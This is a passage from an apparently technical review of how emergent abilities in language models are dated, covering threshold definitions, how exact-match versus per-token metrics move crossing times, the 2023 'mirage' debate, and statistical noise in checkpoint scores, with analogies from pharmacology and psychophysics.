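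To predict E before any model has reached it, Snell and colleagues fine-tuned weaker models, training them a little further on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models start to succeed at a higher loss, and more examples move the bend further. The team measured this shift for different numbers of examples, fitted a curve to it, and extended the curve back to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. Using only checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model, they predicted the bend for models of up to 13 billion parameters on four tests. All four predictions were within 0.1 nats (about 0.14 bits) of the value found later.

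This gives little advance warning. When the team held back the stronger checkpoints, they could predict emergence about four times ahead in training compute on MMLU and GSM8K, and about twice ahead on the other two tests. They also predicted that a LLaMA 2 model would begin to solve a hard set of programming problems at around 325 billion parameters, but no LLaMA 2 model of that size existed to test the prediction.

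This definition also relies partly on hindsight. Snell and colleagues found the true value of E by fitting the bent line to all the models, including the strongest. By that standard, three of the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints had already passed the emergence point on GSM8K, although they scored under 3% and nobody would have noticed without the larger models. If progress speeds up after the bend, adding stronger models also makes the sloping line steeper and can move the estimated bend.

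Howe's more recent work forecasts emergence within a training run and uses a fixed threshold. The first version of the project defined emergence as reaching half of each run's maximum score, but outliers made this rule fail twice. In one Pythia model, a single extreme score late in training distorted the maximum and therefore the emergence date. Howe replaced the rule with a fixed margin: the model must predict a random sequence 2 nats better when it repeats than when it first appears. In the main experiments, the model had to hold that margin at two consecutive checkpoints.

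With that definition, Howe trained 30 small models that differed only in their random seed. In each, a simpler mechanism, which makes the model attend to the previous token, appeared before induction. It crossed a fixed level a median of 975 steps before induction emerged, and the models crossed that level in almost exactly the same order as they acquired induction (a rank correlation of 0.977). A threshold on training loss ranked the models equally well, but they crossed it only 50 steps before induction emerged.

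Howe then fixed the forecasting rule and applied it to new runs. The predicted interval contained the actual time of emergence in 19 of 20 runs across two new set-ups. But halving the learning rate more than doubled the gap between the early sign and the ability, so the gap could not be forecast as a fixed number of steps in general. A ratio worked better. Emergence came at about 1.19 times the step at which the sign appeared, and an interval based on this ratio contained the time of emergence in all five runs of a further test. These are strong results for one simple ability in very small models. The method also needs a known early sign, and most abilities that people worry about have none.

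### How pharmacologists choose between relative and absolute

Pharmacologists face the same choice when they measure a drug's strength. They test a series of concentrations and report the IC50, the concentration that inhibits some process by half. *Cheburator Software for Automatically Calculating Drug Inhibitory Concentrations* describes two kinds of IC50 for drugs that inhibit cell growth. The absolute IC50 is the concentration that blocks 50% of growth, and the relative IC50 is the concentration that produces half of the drug's own maximum effect. If a drug blocks at most 60% of growth, its relative IC50 is the concentration that blocks 30%.

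In the terms used here, the absolute IC50 is a fixed threshold. The relative IC50 is a range threshold with α = 0.5, because it is the halfway point between the curve's lower and upper plateaus. *Guidelines for accurate EC50/IC50 estimation* (Sebaugh, 2011) gives rules for choosing between them and for deciding when the data are good enough to report. Several rules concern the 100% control, a reference sample that shows a complete effect.

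| Measure | When to use it | When to report it |
|---|---|---|
| Relative IC50 | There is no stable 100% control, or the estimate of the 50% level may be off by more than 5% | At least two tested concentrations lie beyond each bend of the curve |
| Absolute IC50 | The 100% control is accurate and stable, and the error in the 50% level is under 5% | At least two concentrations have a predicted response below 50%, and at least two above |

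The reporting rules also work well for learning curves. A relative or range threshold needs at least two checkpoints on the flat part at each end of the curve, and a fixed threshold needs at least two on each side of the crossing. The exam curve in the previous section was still rising at its last checkpoint, so it probably doesn't have enough flat checkpoints for a relative or range threshold, but it has enough checkpoints for a fixed threshold of 50%.

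The rules on which measure to use apply less directly to accuracy tests. An accuracy test has an exact maximum of 100% if its answer key is correct, so the main reason for avoiding the absolute measure no longer applies. It still applies to scores such as surprisal, because nobody knows how well a perfect reader would do. This supports Chang and Bergen's decision to measure each word against the model's own best value.

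A second reason pharmacologists prefer the relative measure is that some drugs have only a partial effect. Campbell, Dymshitz and colleagues (2012), in *Data Standardization for Results Management*, discourage using the absolute IC50 for drugs that block a receptor, because a drug can have a complete curve with two clear plateaus and still never exceed 50% inhibition. *Quantifying Absolute Neutralization Titers against SARS-CoV-2 by a Standardized Virus Neutralization Assay* describes the same problem with antibodies, where weak blood samples may level off too low to reach an absolute level of 90%. GraphPad, which makes statistics software, agrees with specialists who consider the absolute IC50 an unhelpful measure of potency, but notes that researchers use the idea for drugs that slow cell growth.

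For drugs that activate a receptor, Campbell and colleagues define a separate measure for the size of the maximum effect compared with a reference drug. Researchers who use a relative threshold for a language model should likewise report the maximum alongside the crossing time. Campbell and colleagues also advise scientists to choose one definition for each type of experiment and keep to it.

When a plateau is missing from the data, the choice of maximum can change the result considerably. *Assay Operations for SAR Support*, a chapter of the Assay Guidance Manual from the drug company Eli Lilly and a US government research centre, recommends the relative IC50 for most experiments, but includes an example in which the tested concentrations did not reach the top of the curve. The software estimated a top of 128%, although the theoretical value was 100%. Fixing the top at 100% more than doubled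 the IC50.

The chapter recommends reporting a value outside the tested range only as above the highest concentration or below the lowest. A researcher could do the same for a model that has not yet reached a fixed threshold, and write "more than 120,000 steps". The chapter also warns that scientists usually call both measures "the IC50" without saying which they used.

### Guesses and lapses in psychophysics

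Psychologists who study perception have to deal with guessing as well as an imperfect maximum. They might play sounds of increasing loudness and record how often a listener detects them. The resulting curve is called a psychometric function, and *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* writes it as

ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ)F(x)

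where x is the strength of the stimulus and F is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The guess rate γ is the share of correct answers with no perceptible stimulus. The lapse rate λ is the share of errors that people make even when the stimulus is obvious, perhaps because they blinked or pressed the wrong button. The curve therefore runs from γ to 1 − λ, which correspond to c and M.

Both kinds of threshold are in use. *Spectral-temporal processing of naturalistic sounds in monkeys and humans* sets the threshold midway between the two ends of the fitted curve, which is a range threshold with α = 0.5. *ASTEROID*, a test of depth vision with four options per question, uses a fixed threshold of 75% correct. Its guess rate is 0.25 and its assumed lapse rate is 0.03, so the midpoint would be 61%. A patient's result therefore depends partly on which definition is used.

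Researchers usually take the guess rate from the design of the test. *Fitting the psychometric function* gives it as zero for yes-or-no questions and 1/*a* for a choice between *a* options. Many researchers set the lapse rate to zero or a small constant, but the paper warns that wrong values can bias the threshold by an unknown amount.

The alternative is to estimate the lapse rate from the data. Wichmann and Hill (2001), in *The psychometric function*, developed a method for this and proposed keeping the rate between 0 and 0.06. They found that thresholds were essentially unbiased when the rate could vary within limits. The psychologist Nicolaas Prins could not reproduce that result in 2012. His simulations showed systematic errors in both thresholds and slopes, especially when the procedure chose each stimulus based on earlier answers. According to the documentation of the Palamedes Toolbox,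 a software package for fitting these curves, such problems arise because too little data near the upper plateau leaves the fit with almost no information about the lapse rate.

That lesson agrees with Sebaugh's and applies directly to learning curves, but the narrow limits on the lapse rate do not apply. They assume that a person who can see the stimulus will be right nearly every time, so M must be close to 1. A language model that levels off at 60% lacks part of the skill rather than making occasional slips, and its maximum could lie almost anywhere between chance and 100%.

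### Repairs

The first correction is to subtract the chance level from both the score and the maximum, which turns a relative threshold into a range threshold. BIG-Bench makes a similar adjustment, using a low and a high reference score for each task to put its tasks on a common scale. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, note that the low score can come from random guessing and that the high score can be harder to determine.

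Subtracting chance is not enough when a model has learned almost nothing. If the maximum on a four-choice test is 27%, the halfway point is 26%, which an untrained model could pass by luck. The second repair is to require a minimum final score before giving any date. On a two-choice test, a minimum of 60% would put the 90% mark at 54% or higher under the relative rule and at 59% or higher under the range rule. How far the minimum should be above chance depends on how noisy the scores are. Requiring the first checkpoint to score below the threshold also helps, and would rule out a date for the Always Never test. Tests that fail either condition should stay in the results as "not learned", so readers can see how many there were.

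The third repair is to state which maximum the threshold uses. It could be the best checkpoint, the last one, the plateau of a fitted curve or an outside reference such as a perfect score. Readers also need to know how long the run was and whether the score had levelled off. For the invented addition model, a complete statement would be: "The model reached 90% of its best accuracy at 80,000 steps. Its best accuracy was 80%, first reached at 100,000 steps and unchanged when training ended at 120,000. Guessing would score less than 0.1%." That statement will still be true if someone later trains the model to 95%.

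## How the scoring metric moves the threshold

A 50% threshold could mean getting half of whole answers right or half of individual digits right, and a model can reach the two at very different times. The choice of metric, the rule that turns a model's answers into a score, therefore affects when the model crosses the threshold, even when the chance level and the maximum are settled.

### From single tokens to whole answers

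Suppose that an answer is k tokens long and that a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. Under exact match, it earns credit with probability

E = p^k

An exact-match threshold of θ is then equivalent to a threshold of θ^(1/k) on per-token accuracy, the share of tokens that the model gets right. The table shows the per-token accuracy needed to reach three common exact-match thresholds.

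| Tokens in the answer | 10% exact match | 50% exact match | 90% exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 32% | 71% | 95% |
| 5 | 63% | 87% | 98% |
| 10 | 79% | 93% | 99% |

When an answer is five tokens long and all five must be correct, a model that gets 63% of tokens right still fails nine questions in ten. Exact match rises from 10% to 90% as per-token accuracy rises from 63% to 98%, so what the model learned before that hardly shows in the exact-match score.

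The formula can also convert whole-answer scores into per-digit accuracies. Berti and colleagues quote three-digit addition scores of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. If each answer were three independent digits, these scores would correspond to per-digit accuracies of 22%, 43% and 93%, compared with about 10% for guessing. The increase between the two largest models is still large, but the smallest model no longer looks incapable of addition.

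Real errors are not independent, because a missed carry can spoil two digits at once and some sums are harder than others. When mistakes cluster in the same answers, exact match is higher than p^k. With five tokens and a per-token accuracy of 87%, independence gives an exact match of 50%, but the actual score could be as low as 35%, if no answer contained more than one mistake, or as high as 87%, if every wrong answer were wrong in every token. A researcher who has the model's answers should therefore compute both scores directly instead of converting one into the other.

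### Half of the maximum under two metrics

Relative thresholds also depend on the metric. If a model's best per-token accuracy is P and token errors are independent, its best exact-match score on k-token answers is P^k. A threshold at a fraction α of that score corresponds to a per-token accuracy of α^(1/k) × P. For five-token answers, half of the maximum exact-match score corresponds to 87% of the maximum per-token accuracy. Half of the maximum per-token accuracy corresponds to only about 3% of the maximum exact-match score.

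The invented model below answers with five-digit numbers, one token per digit.

| Training steps | Per-token accuracy | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20% | 0.03% |
| 20,000 | 40% | 1% |
| 30,000 | 55% | 5% |
| 40,000 | 66% | 13% |
| 50,000 | 75% | 24% |
| 60,000 | 82% | 37% |
| 70,000 | 88% | 53% |
| 80,000 | 92% | 66% |
| 90,000 | 95% | 77% |
| 100,000 | 96% | 82% |

The model reaches half of its maximum at 30,000 steps on per-token accuracy and at 70,000 steps on exact match. It reaches 90% of its maximum at 70,000 and 90,000 steps, respectively. Using a range threshold, which measures progress from chance level instead of from zero, doesn't close this gap. Subtracting the 10% chance level for single digits raises the halfway mark on per-token accuracy from 48% to 53%, which the model also reaches at 30,000 steps.

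Answer length can also change the emergence order. Suppose the model's per-token accuracy follows this curve on two tasks, one with two-token answers and one with ten-token answers. The model reaches half of its exact-match maximum at 50,000 steps on the first task and at 80,000 on the second, although it learned both equally fast. The emergence order under exact match therefore partly reflects answer length. Because the answers are the same for every model, length might also explain some of the agreement between models that Liu, Sun and colleagues found on their 91 exact-match tasks.

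### Log-probabilities and other negative scores

Some researchers avoid exact match by using the log-probability of the correct answer, which can improve while the model's answers are still wrong. But log-probabilities are never above zero, so a relative threshold doesn't work for them. If a model's log-probability rises from −15 bits to a best value of −2 bits, half of the maximum is −1 bit, which the model never reaches. No model passes a relative threshold on a score whose best value is negative, whether the score is a log-probability or a negated error count, although every model passes one on accuracy.

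A range threshold works, but it requires choosing a floor. Halfway between two log-probabilities is the geometric mean of the two probabilities. Suppose a model ends up giving the correct digit a probability of 90%. If the floor is a random guess from a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, the halfway mark is a probability of 0.5%. If the floor is a random guess among the ten digits, it is 30%. A model could pass the 0.5% mark just by learning that a digit comes next, without learning any arithmetic.

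Scoring by log-probability removes the effect of answer length. The log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. For a k-token answer, the score, its best value and its floor are therefore all k times their per-token averages, so the whole-answer score crosses a range threshold at the same time as the per-token average does.

### The "mirage" argument of 2023

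Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used the link between per-token accuracy and exact match to challenge the jumps that Wei and colleagues had collected. They assumed that a model's loss on each token falls smoothly as a power of its size, so per-token accuracy, p, climbs smoothly towards 100%. Exact match on a long answer of k tokens then stays near zero before rising steeply, while the expected number of wrong tokens, about k(1 − p), falls gradually. They also attributed apparent jumps to having too few test questions to detect low scores and too few large models on the curve.

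"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested this on four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, which multiplied two two-digit numbers and added two four-digit numbers. Under exact match, the ability seemed to jump when the answer had four or five digits. Rescoring the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of token additions, deletions or replacements needed to correct the answer, made the improvement look smooth. Exact-match accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as the formula predicts.

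They also generated more test questions, and every model then scored above chance even under exact match. The lowest score above zero on a test of n questions is 1/n. A model with a per-token accuracy of 25% gets about one five-token answer in 1,000 right, so on a 100-question test it would score zero about nine times in ten. A researcher would need about 3,000 questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. On a small test, an ability can seem to emerge later and more abruptly than it did.

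The team could not query some models, so they surveyed published results on BIG-Bench, which has 39 preferred metrics. They scored emergence by dividing the gap between the best and worst results by the typical change in results from one model size to the next. At most five metrics showed possible emergence. In a list that Jason Wei had labelled by hand, more than 92% of the emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade, which gives full credit if the right option has the highest probability. That share would be less striking if most tasks used those two metrics anyway.

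The team then took tasks on which the scores of Google's LaMDA models had jumped under multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between 1 and the probability of the right answer. The jumps disappeared under the new metric. Berti and colleagues note that this test covered only three tasks, one of which had shown no emergence under multiple-choice grade either.

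Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues created jumps on purpose in image models. One set of networks compressed and reconstructed pictures, with an average error that fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the share of pictures with an error below a chosen cut-off, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. Another set of networks recognised handwritten characters and improved gradually on single images, but their scores jumped when the metric required several images to be right at once. These experiments show that a metric can produce a jump, but not whether it produced any particular jump in a language model. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that language models might still have emergent abilities, and that their argument applied to some earlier claims.

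Berti and colleagues find the evidence weaker than it looks. Edit distance is a doubtful measure of arithmetic, because answering 2724 when the sum is 9724 is only one token off but wrong by 7,000. The plot with extra test questions has a logarithmic accuracy axis, which makes a rise from 10% to nearly 100% look modest. They also consider the emergence score cut-off of 100 too strict, and suggest that scores of 20 to 100 might qualify. But their own example of a sudden rise, from 5% to 10%, 20% and then 90%, has an emergence score of only 8.5, which is below even the looser cut-off. The emergence score may therefore be a poor test when there are few model sizes.

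### Whether smoother metrics help with forecasts

A smooth metric would be most useful if it predicted when exact match would rise. Replying to critics in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei agreed that such a substitute would be very significant, but said he had seen no substantial evidence of one. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Tianshi Li of Northeastern University said that Schaeffer and colleagues had not explained how to predict which metrics would show abrupt improvement, or when.

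*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) introduced PassUntil, which samples so many answers from a model that even a tiny success rate can be measured. Small models that had seemed stuck near zero turned out to be improving steadily. The researchers used such results to predict the code-generation score of a 2.4-billion-parameter model before training it, with a deviation of 0.05%. In 2024, forecasting methods from Wu and Lo and from Snell and colleagues also had some success on multiple-choice tests.

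On multiple-choice tests, however, a continuous metric isn't enough to make scores predictable. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces how accuracy is calculated, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. The calculation starts with the log-probability of the correct option. The next step converts this to a probability and divides it by the total probability of all the listed options. The option with the largest share counts as the model's choice.

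For each question, the team measured how closely the score at each step of its calculation tracked training compute. On a set of science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was log-probability. When the score also accounted for the probabilities of the other options, only about 40% did. Switching to the Brier score made almost no difference, but switching to accuracy weakened the correlation further.

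Accuracy also depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options. Suppose a larger model doubles the probability of the right option from 10% to 20%, but raises that of one wrong option from 5% to 30%. The log-probability of the right option improves, yet the model's answer changes from right to wrong. Forecasting accuracy therefore requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong options too. This substantially qualifies the 2023 argument, because the Brier score was the continuous metric that made LaMDA's jumps disappear.

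### When only complete success counts

Wei also argued that exact match is often what people want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 needs 38, and giving partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary and unhelpful. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* extends this to reasoning, where one wrong step can make every later step wrong. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step chain correctly 36% of the time, and at 99% per step it does so 82% of the time. That four-point improvement per step makes a large difference to someone relying on the final answer.

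The post compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Exact match is the right metric for judging whether a model is good enough at a task that needs complete answers, while a per-token or continuous score is better for dating when the capability starts to appear.

### Jumps that remain under continuous metrics

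Some changes still look sudden under a different metric. Wei points to a BIG-Bench task on converting text to phonetic symbols, where the loss itself has a large kink. Other examples are weaker, such as the jump in French-to-English translation under BLEU that Berti and colleagues cite as evidence from a continuous metric. BLEU counts word sequences shared with a reference translation, and Schaeffer and colleagues had already pointed out that it is discontinuous. Under its usual settings, a perfect three-word translation scores zero because it contains no four-word sequence to match.

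Results from within single training runs are more convincing, because they don't depend on comparing a few separate models. Chen and colleagues checked whether using accuracy had caused the breaks they found in BERT's training. For grammar questions, they replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct sentence divided by the combined probability of the correct and incorrect sentences. For attention to grammatical links, they measured how much attention the right word received instead of whether it received the most. The breaks remained clear on both continuous measures.

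Sudden changes can also appear as researchers alter the training data. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) describes models trained on a mixture of web text and invented biographies. When biographies made up 25% of the mixture or less, accuracy on the biographical facts stayed below 1%. Accuracy was 7% with 30% biographies, 28% with 35% and 58% with 45%, and three random seeds gave similar results. The transition also appeared in validation loss, a continuous metric. Du and colleagues (2024) likewise found jumps under the Brier score, and the runs in Zhao and colleagues' seed experiments still formed separate clusters under a continuous score.

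The mirage argument therefore explains some reported jumps but not all. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, reaches the same conclusion and adds that researchers still can't tell in general which sudden changes in behaviour reflect a change in the model's mechanisms. Rescoring with a continuous metric is an easy first check. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, recommends doing this before any claim of emergence, along with separating questions by difficulty and varying the prompts.

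### A scaling law for the rank of the correct token

Many systems use greedy decoding, which always outputs the most probable token. The correct token then must be more probable than every wrong one, whatever its own probability, as under Baherwani and colleagues' rule. The p in p^k is therefore the share of cases in which the correct token ranks first.

Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*, measured how this share changes with model size. Their metric is the share R of tokens in a text for which the correct token is among the model's top few predictions. The word "relative" refers to this ranking and has nothing to do with a fraction of the maximum. Across 24 models from four families, they found that

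−log R = C × S^(−β)

where S is the number of parameters (leaving out those that encode the vocabulary), and C and β are constants fitted to the data. The fit was very close (an R² of about 0.99) whether they counted only the top prediction or the top 100. It broke down when the list covered a large part of the vocabulary, because almost every correct token is then on it.

For k correct tokens in a row, the law gives a success rate of

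E = exp(−C × k × S^(−β))

This is an S-shaped curve on a logarithmic size axis, and it matched the results on real text. Yue and colleagues conclude that emergence follows from smooth improvement on single tokens, and that longer sequences make the transition sharper.

However, under this formula, going from one token to k tokens has the same effect as dividing the model's size by k^(1/β). On a logarithmic size axis, this moves the curve to the right without making it sharper or otherwise changing its shape. A short answer's curve may look gentler because the plot leaves out its flat beginning. This also applies to the mathematical model that Schaeffer and colleagues used in 2023, which has the same form.

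Most of the fitted values of β for the top prediction were below 0.1. If β is 0.1, a model needs about ten million times as many parameters to reach a given threshold on five tokens as on one. Raising exact match from 10% to 90% takes more than 20 trillion times as many parameters. A law for average text therefore can't explain a jump between two neighbouring model sizes. Such a jump requires per-token accuracy on the task to improve much faster than it does on ordinary text.

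### What a jump in a thresholded score implies

*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (Alpay and Alakkad, June 2026) proves a general version of the argument about metrics. Let s(n) be a score that never falls and approaches 1 as the scale n grows. A second score is 0 while s(n) is below a threshold τ and 1 from then on. The second score jumps when s(n) reaches τ, and this can happen however small a limit is set in advance on the steps in s(n). The proof only needs a sequence that climbs from 0 to 1 in small enough steps, since it has to pass τ somewhere.

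In their example, s is 1 − 1/n and τ is 0.9. When n goes from 9 to 10, s rises only from 0.889 to 0.900, but the thresholded score jumps from 0 to 1.

The theorem applies directly to crossing times. Fixed, relative and range thresholds all turn a curve into a yes-or-no result. A model therefore always seems to gain an ability between two neighbouring checkpoints, so we can't tell from the crossing time whether the change was sudden.

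Alpay and Alakkad also prove that under a continuous metric, small enough steps in the underlying score produce only small steps in the reported one. A large jump in a continuous metric therefore requires a real change in the underlying score. This makes the results from BERT and the invented biographies evidence that not every jump comes from the metric.

Average exact match falls in between. The curve p^k is continuous and its slope is never more than k, so any jump in exact match requires a rise in per-token accuracy at least 1/k as large. For three-digit addition, the 72-point jump from 8% to 80% would require per-digit accuracy to rise by at least 24 points. The formula gives a rise of 50 points, so exact match exaggerates the improvement but doesn't account for all of it.

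Alpay and Alakkad also looked for the effect in nine language models. One set of six questions required two numbers per answer, scored by exact match. Eight of the models got none of the six right, and the ninth, Qwen3 14B, got all of them. They attribute this jump to the metric, because partial credit rose gradually among the weaker models, from 0 to 0.5 to 1.0. But full marks would be 6, so partial credit also jumped, from 1 to 6, and the metric explains little of that gap. They describe the test as deliberately small and do not offer it as evidence for the theorem, which rests on its proof.

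## Locating the crossing in noisy data

A checkpoint's score estimates its true accuracy, which is the share of an unlimited supply of similar questions it would get right. Near a threshold, a few lucky answers can decide whether the checkpoint passes. This luck tends to make the first observed crossing too early and the highest observed score too high.

### Why the first crossing comes too early

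Suppose that a model's true accuracy stays at 40% and the threshold is 50%. On a test of 20 questions, the model passes if it gets at least 10 right, which happens about 24% of the time. If a researcher tests ten checkpoints and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.24)^10 ≈ 0.94

The researcher would almost certainly date the ability to a time when the model didn't have it. The chance of a false crossing rises with the number of checkpoints tested, from 75% with five to over 99% with twenty.

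The same thing happens when the model is improving. If true accuracy starts at 20% and rises by five points per checkpoint, it reaches 50% at the seventh checkpoint. On a 20-question test, the first passing score comes before the seventh checkpoint 63% of the time.

Some real studies use tests this small. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tested models at 20 checkpoints, with 20 examples for each family of puzzles. One model improved on 164 families, got worse on one and stayed at zero on 11. The study used the scores across checkpoints to judge how stable the learning was. A family's first passing score would be a poor basis for dating when the model learned it.

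### Requiring several passes in a row

A persistence rule counts a crossing only if the score stays above the threshold for several checkpoints. The table shows the chance of a false crossing in ten independent checkpoints when true accuracy is 40% and the threshold is 50%.

| Passes required in a row | 20 questions | 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 24% |
| 2 | 38% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 9% | 0.02% |

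Persistence rules can also make a real crossing appear later than it was. A model with a true accuracy of 60% passes a 20-question test 87% of the time, but passes three in a row only 66% of the time. On average, its first run of three passes starts about one checkpoint late. The researcher should date the crossing to the first of the three passes, because using the third would add two more checkpoints of delay.

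*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* uses a stricter rule, which requires the score to stay above the threshold for the rest of training. On a small test, this rule gives dates that are too late. The model with 60% accuracy has a 93% chance of missing the threshold at least once in its next 20 checkpoints, and each miss postpones the date. Scoring one fact at a time, as that study does, avoids the problem of small tests, but a brief dip late in training would still postpone the date.

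These calculations assume that results are independent between checkpoints, but researchers usually give every checkpoint the same questions. If those 20 questions happen to be easy for the model, it will score too high at checkpoint after checkpoint. In the extreme case where every checkpoint gives identical answers, the chance of a false crossing is 24% no matter how many passes the rule requires. Only a larger set of questions reduces this kind of error.

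A model can also lose an ability it really had. *LensLapse* (Okada, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) presents a tool for viewing a model's predictions at each checkpoint. In its example, a 70-million-parameter Pythia model completes "The capital of Japan is the city of". "Tokyo" first became the most probable next word at step 8,000, but it ranked first at only 10 of the 38 checkpoints. Other words ranked above it for most of the period from step 12,000 to step 56,000, and its probability fell to 3.0% before recovering to 8.2% at the end of training.

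The prompt was the same each time, so the choice of questions can't explain these changes. The model first preferred "Tokyo" at step 8,000, but it did not reliably know the capital at that point. Averages over many prompts can hide such reversals. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) followed a million individual tokens through five training runs and reports that combined curves often miss the fluctuations of single examples.

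Reversals matter especially when a researcher searches for the crossing without testing every checkpoint. Baherwani and colleagues used binary search, which tests the middle checkpoint in the remaining range and then discards half the range. This needs about eight tests instead of 154, but it only works if the model never loses the ability after gaining it. They report that this condition held for their tasks. On the "Tokyo" curve, the search could land on any of several crossings.

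### How noisy real scores are

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random seed, and tested each at 21 checkpoints. For a score a on n questions, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

a ± 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n)

The interval averaged plus or minus 8.3 percentage points on COPA, a 100-question test of cause and effect. It averaged 4.0 points on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and 0.9 points on HellaSwag, a set of about 10,000 questions on everyday situations.

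Scores on COPA varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, about half of what the interval implies for independent sets of questions, probably because all ten models answered the same questions. On MMLU, scores varied between seeds by 0.57 points, more than the 0.37 the interval implies, so even a test with about 14,000 questions doesn't guarantee a steady score.

Madaan and colleagues also measured how steadily scores rose, on a scale where 1 means that every checkpoint beat the one before. The value was 0.99 for HellaSwag, 0.56 for COPA and 0.09 for MMLU. A first-crossing rule would work well on the HellaSwag curves but be almost meaningless on the MMLU curves, where the models were still close to guessing. When the models chose between the full texts of the answers instead of the letters A to D, MMLU's value rose to 0.95. Changing the question format can therefore help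 more than adding questions.

Large swings can also occur when a model favors one answer and then switches to the other. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, describes dropping yes-or-no tests such as BoolQ because models kept switching between the more common and the less common answer. If 60% of the correct answers are "yes", a model that switches between always answering "yes" and always answering "no" scores either 60% or 40%, so it would repeatedly cross a 50% threshold even if it understood none of the questions.

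A researcher with only one training run can still estimate the noise from the run's last checkpoints. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found that a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a set of science questions varied over a range of 1.7 points in the last 30 checkpoints. When they trained models with different seeds and different orderings of the data, tests with more noise at the end of a run also varied more between seeds (an R² of 0.82). If a score passes the threshold by less than its usual fluctuation, the crossing is doubtful.

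### Why the observed maximum is too high

Suppose a model has levelled off at a true accuracy of 50%, and a researcher tests it at 20 checkpoints with 100 questions each. Each score has a standard deviation of five percentage points. The highest of 20 independent scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the true value, so the observed maximum will be about 59%.

A threshold of 95% of that maximum is about 56%, which is above the model's true accuracy. About one score in ten would reach it by luck, so roughly two of the 20 checkpoints on the plateau would pass, and the first of these would set the crossing time. A persistence rule doesn't solve this, because three lucky scores in a row are so rare that the ability would usually get no date.

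The table shows how the problem shrinks as the test grows. The last column gives the highest fraction of the observed maximum that does not exceed the true plateau.

| Questions per test | Expected maximum of 20 scores | Highest usable fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59.3% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 53.0% | 94% |
| 10,000 | 50.9% | 98% |

Thresholds set at fractions near 1 are therefore sensitive to this bias. For this plateau, the test needs about 280 questions before a 90% threshold falls to the model's true accuracy, and almost 10,000 before a 98% threshold like that of Blevins and colleagues does. Correlated scores would reduce the bias, and a longer plateau would increase it because the researcher would be taking the highest of more scores.

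The error matters much less for thresholds set at a low fraction. Half of 59.3% is 29.6%, instead of the correct 25%. On a curve that rises three points per 1,000 steps, this delays the crossing by about 1,500 steps. The same error near the top of the curve, where it is almost flat, can move the crossing to anywhere on the plateau.

The simplest solution is to average the scores on the plateau instead of taking the highest. If the curve is flat, the average of the last five scores has no upward bias, and its standard deviation in this example is 2.2 points. The final score alone is also unbiased, but its standard deviation is five points. Heineman and colleagues used small models to predict which of two large models would have the higher average score across 30 tests. Averaging scores from the last few checkpoints raised the share of correct predictions from 68.9% to 71.3%.

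### What happens between checkpoints

Even with scores measured without error, a researcher only knows that the crossing happened after the last checkpoint that failed and no later than the first one that passed. Statisticians call such a crossing time interval-censored. In the invented addition curve from the first section, the score was 24% at 60,000 steps and 52% at 70,000, so it crossed 40% in between. The first passing checkpoint gives an estimate of 70,000 steps, the midpoint gives 65,000, and a straight line between the scores gives about 65,700. The straight-line estimate is more precise only if the score rose steadily between the two checkpoints.

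Baherwani and colleagues use the midpoint between checkpoints, which can be wrong by at most half the gap between them. That is 500 steps for most of a Pythia run, but the gaps are uneven. Howe found that five sets of Pythia models all had almost no induction ability at 1.07 billion tokens and nearly all of it at the next checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion. The models' crossing times look identical but could differ by almost a factor of two.

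Wide gaps between checkpoints also make it harder to tell the order in which tasks emerge. With only about 20 checkpoints per model, if a model learned all 91 of Liu, Sun and colleagues' tasks, at least five would have to share a crossing time. The researcher should treat those tasks as tied, because the data can't show which came first.

The number of steps a persistence rule covers also depends on the spacing between checkpoints. Billa saved a checkpoint every 100 steps up to step 10,000, every 500 up to step 50,000 and every 2,000 after that. A rule that requires three passes in a row therefore covers 200 steps early in training and 4,000 late. Stating the requirement in steps keeps it the same throughout.

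Saving more checkpoints narrows the interval but gives a first-crossing rule more chances to be wrong. One solution is to find the approximate crossing with widely spaced checkpoints, then test the checkpoints near it on many more questions.

### Smoothing and fitting a curve

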